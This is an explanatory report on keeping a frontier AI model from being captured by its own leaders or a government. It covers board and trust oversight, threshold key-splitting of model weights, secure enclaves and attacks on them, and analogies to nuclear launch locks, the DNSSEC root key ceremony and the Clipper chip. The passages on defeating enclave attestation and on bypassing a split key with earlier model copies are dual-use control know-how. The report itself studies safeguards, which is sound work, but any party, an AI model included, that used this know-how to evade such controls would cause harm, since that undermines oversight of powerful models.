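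The trustees include the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Trustees need someone to tell them when there is a reason to dismiss a chief executive, though they could do so without understanding training code.

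Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. The trust chose both. Anthropic could require this committee's consent before anyone changes the approvers for weight access or exempts an account from logging. The security team could report any such request directly to the committee. This would give directors chosen by the trust a say over controls that a chief executive can currently override.

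Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This argument has some merit, because shareholders who wanted faster profits might remove safety controls sooner than the founders would. But experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The founders are also a group of seven, so relying on their good intentions offers little protection if they are the ones who seize power.

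### Staff as a check

Employees can refuse an order or tell someone outside the company about it. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

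The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

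The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. A company that guards dangerous models must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, or most of its controls on junior staff would have little effect. Yet the same power can frighten employees who have something important to report. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

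The case is relevant to two-person approval, although it doesn't involve a power grab. An engineer who refuses a chief executive's request needs to know that they won't lose their job for refusing and that they can raise their concerns with someone outside the company. If the company decides afterwards whether raising those concerns was a breach of trust, many engineers will approve the request.

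Staff are still talking, however, and some told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. A large secret project would be hard to hide from such a workforce. But as AI takes over the work, the chief executive will have less to lose by firing employees who object. A law protecting employees from dismissal for reporting misuse of internal models to a named outside body would therefore help most if Congress passed it while the companies still depend on their engineers.

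## Splitting a key among several holders

Encrypting a model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, doesn't protect it from a chief executive who can demand the key. A threshold scheme splits the key into n shares and requires any k of them to use it. If people outside the company hold enough of the shares, its leaders can't decrypt the model on their own.

### How a threshold scheme works

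Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts with eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution instead builds on the geometric fact that two points determine a straight line, while a single point leaves its slope completely open.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 16, and 22, for example, becomes 5.

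| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | f(1) = 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| B | f(2) = 7 + 10 = 17 | 0 |
| C | f(3) = 7 + 15 = 22 | 5 |

A and B find the secret by extending the line back to x = 0. They compute f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2) = 24 − 0 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. B and C compute f(0) = 3f(2) − 2f(3) = −10, which is also 7 modulo 17.

A alone learns nothing about the secret. A's share fits a secret of 0 if the slope is 12, and a secret of 1 if the slope is 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. No amount of computing power changes this, so a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December can't help A recover the secret from one share, though it might break the cipher that locks the weights.

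Schemes with higher thresholds use curves. A 3-of-5 scheme, for example, hides the secret in the parabola f(x) = secret + ax + bx², because three points determine a parabola. Each share is as long as the secret, so splitting a terabyte of weights directly would be clumsy. A company would instead encrypt the weights with a 32-byte key and split the key.

### What the key could unlock

The simplest use of a split key is to protect stored weights. This suits models that nobody needs day to day, such as backups or models the company has withdrawn. It does much less for a model with millions of users, because readable copies must stay on the servers all the time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body controls the decryption keys. According to the paper,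 locking does not prevent misuse inside the company after training.

A large training run could also require the holders' approval before it starts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this idea "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings, because nobody has built a prototype.

A third use is signing updates. Servers would load a model only if enough holders had signed its fingerprint, so a chief executive could no longer change the approved list alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same principle to rules built into AI chips, where different kinds of update could require different approvers.

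The version of a model without guardrails is probably the most useful thing to lock to prevent capture. Only a few testers need it, and waiting a day for approval does them little harm.

### The moment the key comes back together

Suppose three of five holders approve a two-week test of a guardrail-free model. They send their shares to a computer, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights into its memory. An administrator who controls that computer can then copy the decrypted weights and run the model without the holders' approval.

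Shamir's own example has the same gap. A company's cheque-signing device accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key and then destroys it. Everyone has to trust the device to destroy the key. A company can replace a signing key once it discovers the theft, but nobody can recall stolen model weights.

Researchers have worked on several ways to close the gap. The table compares them by maturity and cost.

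| Remedy | Maturity | Measured cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | On sale, but barely tried for jointly held models | About 1–3% of speed in the best case, up to 30% more delay in another test | The chipmaker, and anyone who can touch the machine |
| Threshold signatures | In commercial use elsewhere | Negligible for occasional approvals | Gives permission but doesn't hide the weights |
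| Computing on shares | Research | 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens with a small model | Far too slow for heavy use |
| Models nobody holds whole | Simulated on one machine | 3% more delay, 10% more memory | Holders can pool their pieces |

### Rebuilding the key inside secure hardware

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory stays encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. With an enclave, joint approval could work like this:

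1. The holders agree on a program that runs the model, logs its use and has no function for exporting the weights.
2. The operator loads the program. The chip measures it and signs the result using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is attestation.
3. Each holder checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the agreed program.
4. Each holder sends a share, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
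5. The program rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model, all inside the enclave.

The program could also erase the key after a fixed time, so that further use needed fresh approval.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still called this use of enclaves hypothetical. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial of something close to it by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. An enclave hosted one party's model and the other party's biology questions, and hid each party's material from the other. The evaluation took under two hours. But the model was the tiny GPT-2, and both it and the questions were already public, so nobody had a reason to attack the setup.

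The slowdown from this protection is modest. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed a well-configured model by about 1–3%, and training on eight chips by 10–13%. Without their adjustments, standard software slowed by 30–40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but other tests on Nvidia's older H100 chip also found tolerable slowdowns. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the model produced 4–8% less text per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited 21–30% longer. Testers of a guardrail-free model could tolerate any of these slowdowns. The results may not hold for a frontier training run, which spans thousands of chips in many machines, because Asad and Grunseid tested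 only one machine.

They also assumed the hardware was secure. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, presents an attack on that hardware. The attacker places a device between a computer's processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker can then extract the keys used for attestation and run AI workloads without protection. A keyholder might therefore send a share to an unprotected machine whose attestation looked valid.

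AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans to fix this, because physical attacks are outside what the product is meant to resist. Intel (2025) takes the same position. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the attacker has to install a device on the machine itself, so a tightly guarded data centre is safer.

Guards at a data centre can keep out thieves, but they work for the company that runs it, so other key holders can't rely on them to stop that company. Jointly held weights would need a site that another party guards, or inspectors from several holders who watch the machines. The chipmaker also needs watching, because a government that could compel it to sign false attestations could fool every holder at once. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,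 suggest that rival blocs each build a security processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's chip.

### Signing and computing without the whole key

Holders can sign a message without rebuilding the key. In the example modulo 17, suppose that signing a message meant multiplying it by the secret, 7. The correct signature for message 3 would be 7 × 3 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. A multiplies the message by A's share and gets 36, which reduces to 2. B does the same with B's share and gets 0. Combining these results by the same rule as before gives the correct signature, 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, without anyone calculating the secret.

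This toy version is useless because anyone could divide 4 by 3 to find the key. Real threshold signatures replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can feasibly reverse. Firms that store cryptocurrency already use these signatures, which are also the obvious tool for approving updates and training runs. But a signature only gives permission, so someone still has to ensure that the machines won't run without it. It also doesn't hide the weights while a model is running.

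The same method could in principle run a whole model. A model mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so each server could hold a share of every weight and calculate with its shares, and the servers together would reveal only the combined answer. The steps in between, such as comparing two numbers, are harder because the servers have to exchange messages and use up random key material that can be used only once.

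Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, made these steps faster. Their system, running on two servers, took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens (words or parts of words) using a model with 8 billion weights, and consumed 160 gigabytes of one-time material. It was designed to hide the user's prompt. It treats the weights as public by default but can also use weights split into shares. It assumes that the two servers follow the rules and don't collude.

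*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier three-party system that needed about five minutes to generate each token. At that speed, a thousand-token answer would take three and a half days. Adding holders makes these systems slower. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that, even for very small networks, going from two parties to five increased the delay from under a second to several seconds.

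Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted data, so it could be another way to protect a model's weights while the model runs. However, it is often used to protect the user's data instead. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), for example, the user's prompt stays encrypted while the server holds the weights in readable form.

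### Models that no party holds whole

Another approach gives each party a piece of the model itself. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed this and examined how much training someone would need to replace a missing piece. The amount depended less on the piece's size than on its type and its position in the model. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) similarly splits a model's layers among servers, and relies on at least one server staying honest.

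A patient attacker could still join such a network many times under different names and collect the pieces one by one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a system that prevents this by repeatedly changing the pieces. Suppose one piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a total of 30. The parties double the first and halve the second, to get 12 and 2.5. The total is still 30, but someone who combines the old first piece with the new second piece gets 15. The real system uses large random matrices, and in the test of its overhead it changed the pieces every 30 seconds.

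That added 3% to response times, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory. Training took 1.6% longer. Rebuilding a working model from mismatched pieces took at least 60% of the compute needed to train one from scratch. These results come from simulations on a single machine with models of about a billion weights or fewer, and the security depends on most participants being honest. Long and colleagues also warn that nobody can inspect or disable a model spread out like this. Auditors therefore could not search its weights for a hidden loyalty.

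The design is meant for many volunteers, where no group controls more than a small fraction of the machines. It would work poorly with five keyholders who each held a fifth of the model, because all five could pool their pieces and any one of them could stop the model by leaving.

For a 3-of-5 version, the holders would need to duplicate pieces of the model. They could cut it into ten pieces and give copies of each piece to a different set of three holders. Any three holders would then have the whole model, but any two would have nine of the ten pieces. Two holders in a 3-of-5 Shamir scheme learn nothing about the key from their shares, whereas these two would only have to retrain the missing tenth. The results of Martic and colleagues suggest that this could be easy or hard, depending on which tenth was missing.

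### The odds of collusion

Assume that a 3-of-5 scheme works perfectly and that each holder has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three captured holders, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The group therefore falls with a probability of about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

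If there is also a 5% chance that one authority, such as a president with emergency powers, can command all five holders, the total risk rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. Most of that risk comes from the shared authority, which splitting the key doesn't protect against.

Raising the threshold barely helps with that event, and it makes the scheme easier to block. Three unavailable holders can stop a 3-of-5 scheme, because only two remain. The last column below assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable or unwilling when needed.

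| Threshold | Chance of capture, holders independent | Chance of capture with the 5% common authority | Holders who can block use | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 1 | 41% |

The percentages for individual holders are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. Choosing holders whom nobody can command together does more good than adding holders or raising the threshold. If the same authority could command only two of the five, it would still need one of the other three, and the 5.8% would drop to about 2.2%. If it could command only one, the 5.8% would drop to about 1.1%.

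### Who should hold the shares

The developer needs a share to take part in decisions about its own model, but it should not be able to reach the threshold through shares held by its employees, directors and suppliers. Shamir showed in 1979 how to give important people more shares. In his example, a company's president holds three, enough to sign a cheque alone. Letting one holder unlock a guardrail-free model alone would defeat the purpose of splitting the key.

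Other possible holders include a regulator, an auditor who answers to the legislature, a university, a civil society group and a foreign government's AI institute. A rival developer would have a motive to refuse both improper and proper requests. Choosing holders from different professions is not enough, because five American institutions could all receive a letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June, all on the same day. Some might go to court, but the scheme would fail as soon as three complied.

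Protection against a government therefore needs holders outside its reach. Giving foreigners three of five shares would go too far, because those three could open the model without any American. It is better to split the key into two parts, one for three domestic holders and one for three foreign holders, and require two holders from each group. With the same 10% and 5% as before, and an authority that can command only the domestic holders, the chance of capture is about 0.2%. The drawback is a 5.5% chance that at least one group can't provide two holders when asked.

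The US government would probably not let foreigners block the use of a leading American model. Splitting a key between countries would better suit a project that several allies paid for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical project of this kind and mentions two ways to handle its weights. Keeping them in one secure cluster would be compatible with a split key. Sending them to licensed organisations in each member country would create parallel access, and no member could then veto what another did with its copy.

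### Replacing holders

When a holder retires, or an institution closes or changes hands, the organisers can use Shamir's scheme to issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new line through it. In the earlier example, changing the slope from 5 to 3 gives B a new share of 13. Combining A's old share of 12 with B's new one gives 2 × 12 − 13 = 11, which is the wrong secret.

But old shares still work with one another, so if A and B both kept their originals, they could always recover 7. Holders who leave have to destroy their shares, and nobody can prove that they did. After a serious dispute, it would be safer to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and delete every copy encrypted with the old one.

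The power to appoint holders matters as much as the shares. A chief executive who can replace three of five holders controls the key, even if the cryptography is sound. Separate bodies could each appoint one holder for a fixed term, with the terms ending at different times, so that a group seeking control would have to win over several bodies and wait for terms to expire. Nobody should be able to dismiss a holder for refusing a request.

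### Emergencies

Ansari lists how to treat an unresponsive signatory among the open questions for joint approval. Suppose hackers are attacking hospitals and the defenders want an unrestricted model at once, but three key holders are asleep or unreachable. If silence counts as consent, a group trying to seize control of the model only has to cut off the holders' phones. If silence counts as refusal, an attacker can cut off the phones to keep the defenders locked out.

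If a key holder doesn't respond to a request to use a guardrail-free model, that should count as a refusal. Anyone trying to capture the model would look first for an emergency master key, and a head of government planning to seize power would very likely declare an emergency. Deputies in different time zones can cover for unavailable holders without creating a way around the scheme.

Keeping existing rules can require less agreement than changing them. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that stop working unless approvers renew permission. A few refusals could then shut down every device. They suggest that one signature might be enough to extend the current rules, while new rules would need much broader support.

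Stopping a model could also require fewer holders than starting one. If any one holder could stop it, a captured holder could abuse that power, and with five holders there is a 41% chance that at least one is captured. To limit this, a stop order from one holder could lapse after a few days unless others confirmed it.

### Whether holders know what they are approving

A holder receives a request and a fingerprint of the program or model, but the fingerprint doesn't show what that program or model will do. To check a program, the holder needs engineers who can read its source code, build it themselves and see whether the fingerprints match. For a new model, the holder also needs test results they trust. Even careful holders could unanimously approve a model with a secret loyalty that no test had found.

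The holders can't review every question that users put to the model either. If they simply approve "safety testing" for a month, the testers can ask it anything, including how to plan a coup. A narrower approval would specify the program, the team, the purpose and a query limit, and would require the enclave to send a log to every holder. Holders could then refuse to renew the approval if the log looked wrong.

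All this costs money, and a holder that depends on the developer for its budget or technical advice isn't independent. The problem will grow as AI writes more of the code, because holders will need AI to review what they sign. If they all use the developer's model, the developer will in effect have a say in every vote.

### Copies outside the scheme

Whoever creates the shares knows the whole key and could keep it. The holders can avoid this by making the key together. Each one picks a secret number, hides it in a random curve and sends every other holder a different point on that curve. Each holder then adds up the points they received and one they kept from their own curve. The totals are shares of a key equal to the sum of all the secret numbers, which nobody has calculated. With public-key encryption, the company can encrypt a file so that only this key can decrypt it, without seeing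 the key.

Copies of the weights are harder to deal with. During training, developers save the model regularly so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work, and the late versions are nearly as good as the final one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that developing a model involves many teams and leaves many people with access to the weights. If the company encrypts the finished model and splits the key, any of those people may still have an earlier copy that can be run without the key.

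To prevent this, the weights would have to stay inside enclaves from the start of training. Nobody has measured the cost of doing that for a frontier-sized run. Someone other than the developer would also have to confirm that no copy had left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a few locations and protecting them from insiders with security that another party can verify. It warns that security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years.

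A lock built into the model could make an unauthorized copy less useful. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes models that work properly only with a key, but it leaves sharing that key among several holders to future work. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the readiness of weight security as "medium", which means it still needs significant effort. They rate models that run only on particular hardware as "low", their grade for ideas without a working prototype.

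The developer can also train another model, because the holders' key doesn't cover its data, methods or engineers. If algorithms keep improving at the rate RAND reported, matching a locked model after two years would take an eighth of the original compute. The holders would also need authority over each new model and a way to learn that a training run was under way.

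## Split control in practice: nuclear weapons, the internet's root key and the Clipper chip

Joint control of a frontier model is largely untried, so evidence on how it works in practice has to come from other fields. The US military has long required two people to handle a nuclear weapon. Since 2010 an internet body has needed outsiders' help to use one of its most sensitive keys. In 1993 the US government proposed splitting the keys to encrypted telephones between two of its agencies.

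### Two people and a coded lock

Under the two-person rule, two qualified people must be present, each watching the other, whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or the equipment that controls it. This stops a thief or a deranged crew member from acting alone. It fails if the two agree to break the rules, or if one of them is asleep.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The early worry was about Europe, where the United States had assigned some of its weapons to allied forces. An official review, the Partridge report, found the safeguards adequate for weapons under US control but recommended steps to stop anyone seizing the others, according to a historical briefing reposted by OpEdNews (2020). Commanders already had orders not to fire without specific authority from the US commander in Europe, but those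 orders couldn't stop someone willing to disobey them.

In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands. His memorandum, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covers American forces as well as allied ones, so the locks also guarded against American officers acting on their own.

The Minuteman, a missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos, has a similar lock. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, describes how it has worked since 1977:

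1. Higher authority sends the crew a launch order that contains an unlock code.
2. The crew dial the code into a panel in their underground control centre.
3. A crew member turns a switch, which sends the code on and prepares the missiles to accept a launch command.
4. The crew turn their keys to launch.

Without the code, the missiles ignore the keys.

### The argument over the eight zeros

Whether the Minuteman lock did anything before 1977 is disputed. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed it did and told Blair he had personally seen to its installation. Blair replied that everyone knew the combination, because Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set it to all zeros. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes a passage in which McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

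The military denied this when the House Armed Services Committee asked, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition says the panel's code wheels "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist from that period includes a step for turning the switch but none for entering a code. A step for entering the code first appears in the 1978 edition. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, which says the command needed to end the control centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them.

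Blair, who selected these extracts, had founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, so he was not neutral. But he gives page references, and the military's denial, as reported, concerns only the digits. According to the 1977 history, the code was inside the control centre, where the crew could use it. If that is right, the lock could not have stopped a crew from launching without permission, whatever the digits were.

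Strategic Air Command made the change to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, who would work more often and need to nap on duty. With one person asleep, the two-person rule no longer protected the missiles, so the command needed a lock that worked. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule.

The Air Force now changes the codes every year. This means visiting each launch site, which can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*.

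If Blair is right, Defense Secretary McNamara spent years believing in a safeguard that its operators had switched off. He had the authority to order the lock but apparently no independent way to check it. A company's board could easily be in the same position with a rule that two people must approve access to a model's weights.

### What the locks leave to the president

Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the missiles, describes part of its task as preventing launches "without the president's orders". The locks don't prevent a launch that the president orders. In US practice, the president alone makes that decision and may consult advisers, but doesn't need their consent or that of Congress. Officers who receive the order check that it is genuine. They could refuse an order they thought illegal, but that depends on their judgement and courage, and no lock enforces a refusal.

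The usual defence of this arrangement is that incoming missiles might leave a president only minutes to decide, and that an enemy could prevent a response by killing whoever had to give the second approval.

The need for speed also led President Eisenhower to let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons in some emergencies without asking him. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them. Someone studying the official chain of command would have missed several of the people who could start a nuclear war. An emergency procedure for a jointly held AI model could weaken joint control in the same way, particularly if its terms were secret.

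Nuclear locks therefore give the person at the top more control over everyone below. A developer that copied the design would protect its model from its engineers but give the code to its chief executive, and a government would give it to the president. Either arrangement might be a sensible defence against theft, but it would make capture easier for the person holding the code.

### The key at the top of the internet

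The internet's naming system turns names like example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who forges its answers can send people to a fake site. A set of extensions called DNSSEC prevents this with digital signatures, which each level of the system uses to authenticate the one below. A single root key is at the top. Its private half makes signatures, and computers around the world hold its public half to check them.

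The root key signs only other keys. Verisign, the company that publishes the top-level directory, uses those keys for its everyday work, so the root key can stay in a safe for most of the year.

In 2008, before the internet's root key system existed, the US government considered several ways to run it. One, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have given each of several organisations a fragment of the key. The system engineers eventually built has one operator, an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN. The affiliate invites outsiders to take part whenever it uses the key, and keeps copies of the key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

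### How a signing ceremony runs

The operator holds a signing ceremony about four times a year:

1. Two staff members together open a secure room.
2. Two others open its safes. One contains the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the key. The other contains smart cards in separate deposit boxes.
3. Outside volunteers called crypto officers unlock their boxes with metal keys that they have brought from home, and take out their cards.
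4. The device accepts three cards, one after another, and becomes active.
5. It signs the keys that Verisign will use over the next three months.
6. Staff shut it down, seal the equipment in numbered bags that show any tampering, and lock everything away.

Each site has seven crypto officers, and at least three must be present whenever the device is active. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars the officers from belonging to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Rebuilding the system after a disaster requires the agreement of five of seven other outsiders, who hold shares of a recovery key.

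The policy also publishes the cards' PIN, 11223344, which resembles the missile crews' zeros. Publishing it does little harm, though, because the PIN is useless without the cards and nobody relies on it.

Under IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, at least 13 people must attend, five of them outsiders: the three officers, an auditor and a Verisign representative. One staff member runs the ceremony from a script that lists every step, and another records any departure from it. The operator streams the event and later posts the video, the script and the software. Members of the public can apply to attend.

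### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff in El Segundo were upgrading the lock on a safe when the bolt stuck, even though the combination was correct. In *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Davies (2020), who ran the operation, describes about 20 hours of drilling across two days, which became harder when the lock's anti-burglary defences went off. The ceremony took place four days late.

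The pandemic was a more serious test, because officers from several countries could no longer travel to the next ceremony, due in April. One option was for staff to force open the officers' boxes. In *The Best Laid Plans…*, Damas (2020), one of the outside representatives, called this the least desirable option but also the most likely. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the cards without their holders present "will shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

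In the end four of the seven officers sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate, but the officers followed on a private video call and could interrupt. ICANN's board had approved the plan. To avoid another ceremony during the pandemic, staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three and released the signatures in stages.

These events exposed a limit of the "three of seven" rule. The smart cards never leave the operator's building, and staff had already drilled out the boxes of two officers who resigned, so they could get at the cards without the officers' help. The rule works partly as a threshold scheme, but much of its strength comes from the chance that someone will notice a violation. As Davies says, "undetected access is what we are primarily designing against".

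The officers accepted the 2020 arrangement because they knew about it, agreed to it and watched. A captor would prefer to declare an emergency and act without the officers' knowledge, agreement or observation. Davies also found that scattering officers around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". Both sites are in the United States, so foreign officers could protest if the US government seized the equipment but could not physically prevent it.

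### Replacing the key

The operator can replace a stolen root key, but not quickly. It switched to a new key on 11 October 2026, only the second change since the system began. Staff had generated the key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, and computers that update automatically had to detect it for 30 days before accepting it. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the body that manages Japan's internet names, reports that the change went as planned, although it affected some systems. The operator will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

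ICANN had planned a change every three years. According to slides published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, Covid delayed this one, and then the operator had to abandon a key it made in 2023 because the hardware was reaching the end of its life. In an emergency the operator would presumably move faster and accept more disruption.

### Why the ceremony works

Part of the answer is that the officers approve very little. The policy allows the key to sign only one set of records, apart from a test that proves someone holds the key. Each signature may last at most 21 days and must normally expire within 180 days. Because the task is narrow, the operator can write down every step beforehand and outsiders can follow along. The task is also rare enough that volunteers can fly in for it.

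A thief would also gain little from stealing the key. They would still need a way to intercept their victims' traffic, and many websites have separate encryption certificates that would expose a fake site. Using the stolen key widely would create signatures that matched no public ceremony, and the operator could then replace the key.

The ceremony's good record is evidence that strangers can run a joint procedure for years, cope with broken equipment and keep most people's trust. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a president or a billionaire badly wanted the key, because neither has had much reason to want it.

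### The Clipper chip

The keepers of the Clipper chip's keys would have guarded something that governments want much more, the ability to listen to private calls. The chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, would encrypt telephone calls strongly but still let the police wiretap them, an arrangement called key escrow.

Each chip had its own permanent key. The government would split that key into two parts and give one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the other to an office in the Treasury. Neither part was any use alone. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that every encrypted conversation began with a copy of its temporary key, locked so that the government could open it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would collect both parts of the permanent key, use them to unlock the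 temporary key and then decrypt the call.

A caller might try to leave out the locked copy, so the receiving chip refused to decrypt a call unless the packet that was supposed to contain the copy passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check was too weak. It was 16 bits long, so a packet of random data had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer could try random packets until one passed. The receiving chip would then accept the call, and the police would find nothing usable in the packet.

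Callers could use the government's cipher and still keep the government from listening in. Blaze had not broken the encryption, so a stranger couldn't listen in either.

NIST (1994) responded that the scheme had met its "basic design objective" of giving users secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. This was a fair answer to anyone who thought the calls themselves were now insecure. NIST also stressed that the chip was voluntary, but that meant a criminal didn't need Blaze's trick and could buy another encryption product. Few customers wanted a telephone with a government key in it, and the plan collapsed within a few years.

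Users defeated the scheme by bypassing it, without having to corrupt either keeper. A company's leaders could similarly bypass a split key by running an earlier copy of the model.

### Two agencies under one president

Critics also objected that the two agencies holding the key parts, NIST and the Treasury, both belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal police who would ask them for keys. Wiretap law required a court's approval in ordinary criminal cases, but the court held neither part of the key. If a president had ordered both agencies to hand over their parts without a warrant, an official could have resigned or leaked the order, but the cryptography would not have prevented the handover.

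Giving one part to the courts, or to a body outside the government, would have answered much of this objection. It would also have slowed urgent wiretaps, and the police would have had to trust that body with the names of people under investigation.

A split key for frontier models would have the same weakness if Congress gave one share each to Commerce and the Treasury, whose secretaries negotiated with OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

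### Comparing them with an AI model

| | Nuclear weapons | Root key | Clipper chip | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do people use it? | Not in war since 1945 | About four times a year | For each wiretapped phone | Constantly |
| What does one approval allow? | A nuclear strike | Signing one set of records | Listening to one phone's calls | Almost any task a user can describe |
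| What would a captor gain? | Enormous coercive power | Little | Secret surveillance | Potentially enormous power |
| What can others do after misuse? | Very little | Replace the key | Replace the phone, though the calls are no longer private | Shut down known copies, but not recall stolen ones |

The differences in frequency and scope matter most for daily use of a model. A model answering one request a second would handle nearly eight million between two quarterly ceremonies. The crypto officers can also check every step against a script, while people judging an AI request have to guess its purpose. A request to sort a list of army officers by loyalty, for example, might come from a historian or from someone planning a coup.

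Ceremonies would suit rarer decisions much better, such as approving a new version or unlocking a model without guardrails. Gathering thirteen people four times a year would cost very little compared with a training run. The developer could publish the script and the video without revealing the weights. Unlike the root key's operator, it should let the holders take their cards home, so that staff couldn't drill into the place where they're stored.

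The root key's operator can concentrate on detecting misuse because it can replace the key afterwards. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, so detecting their theft is less useful. Detection would still help if a chief executive secretly unlocked a guardrail-free model, as long as courts, directors or rival companies had time to act before the model gave that executive a decisive advantage.

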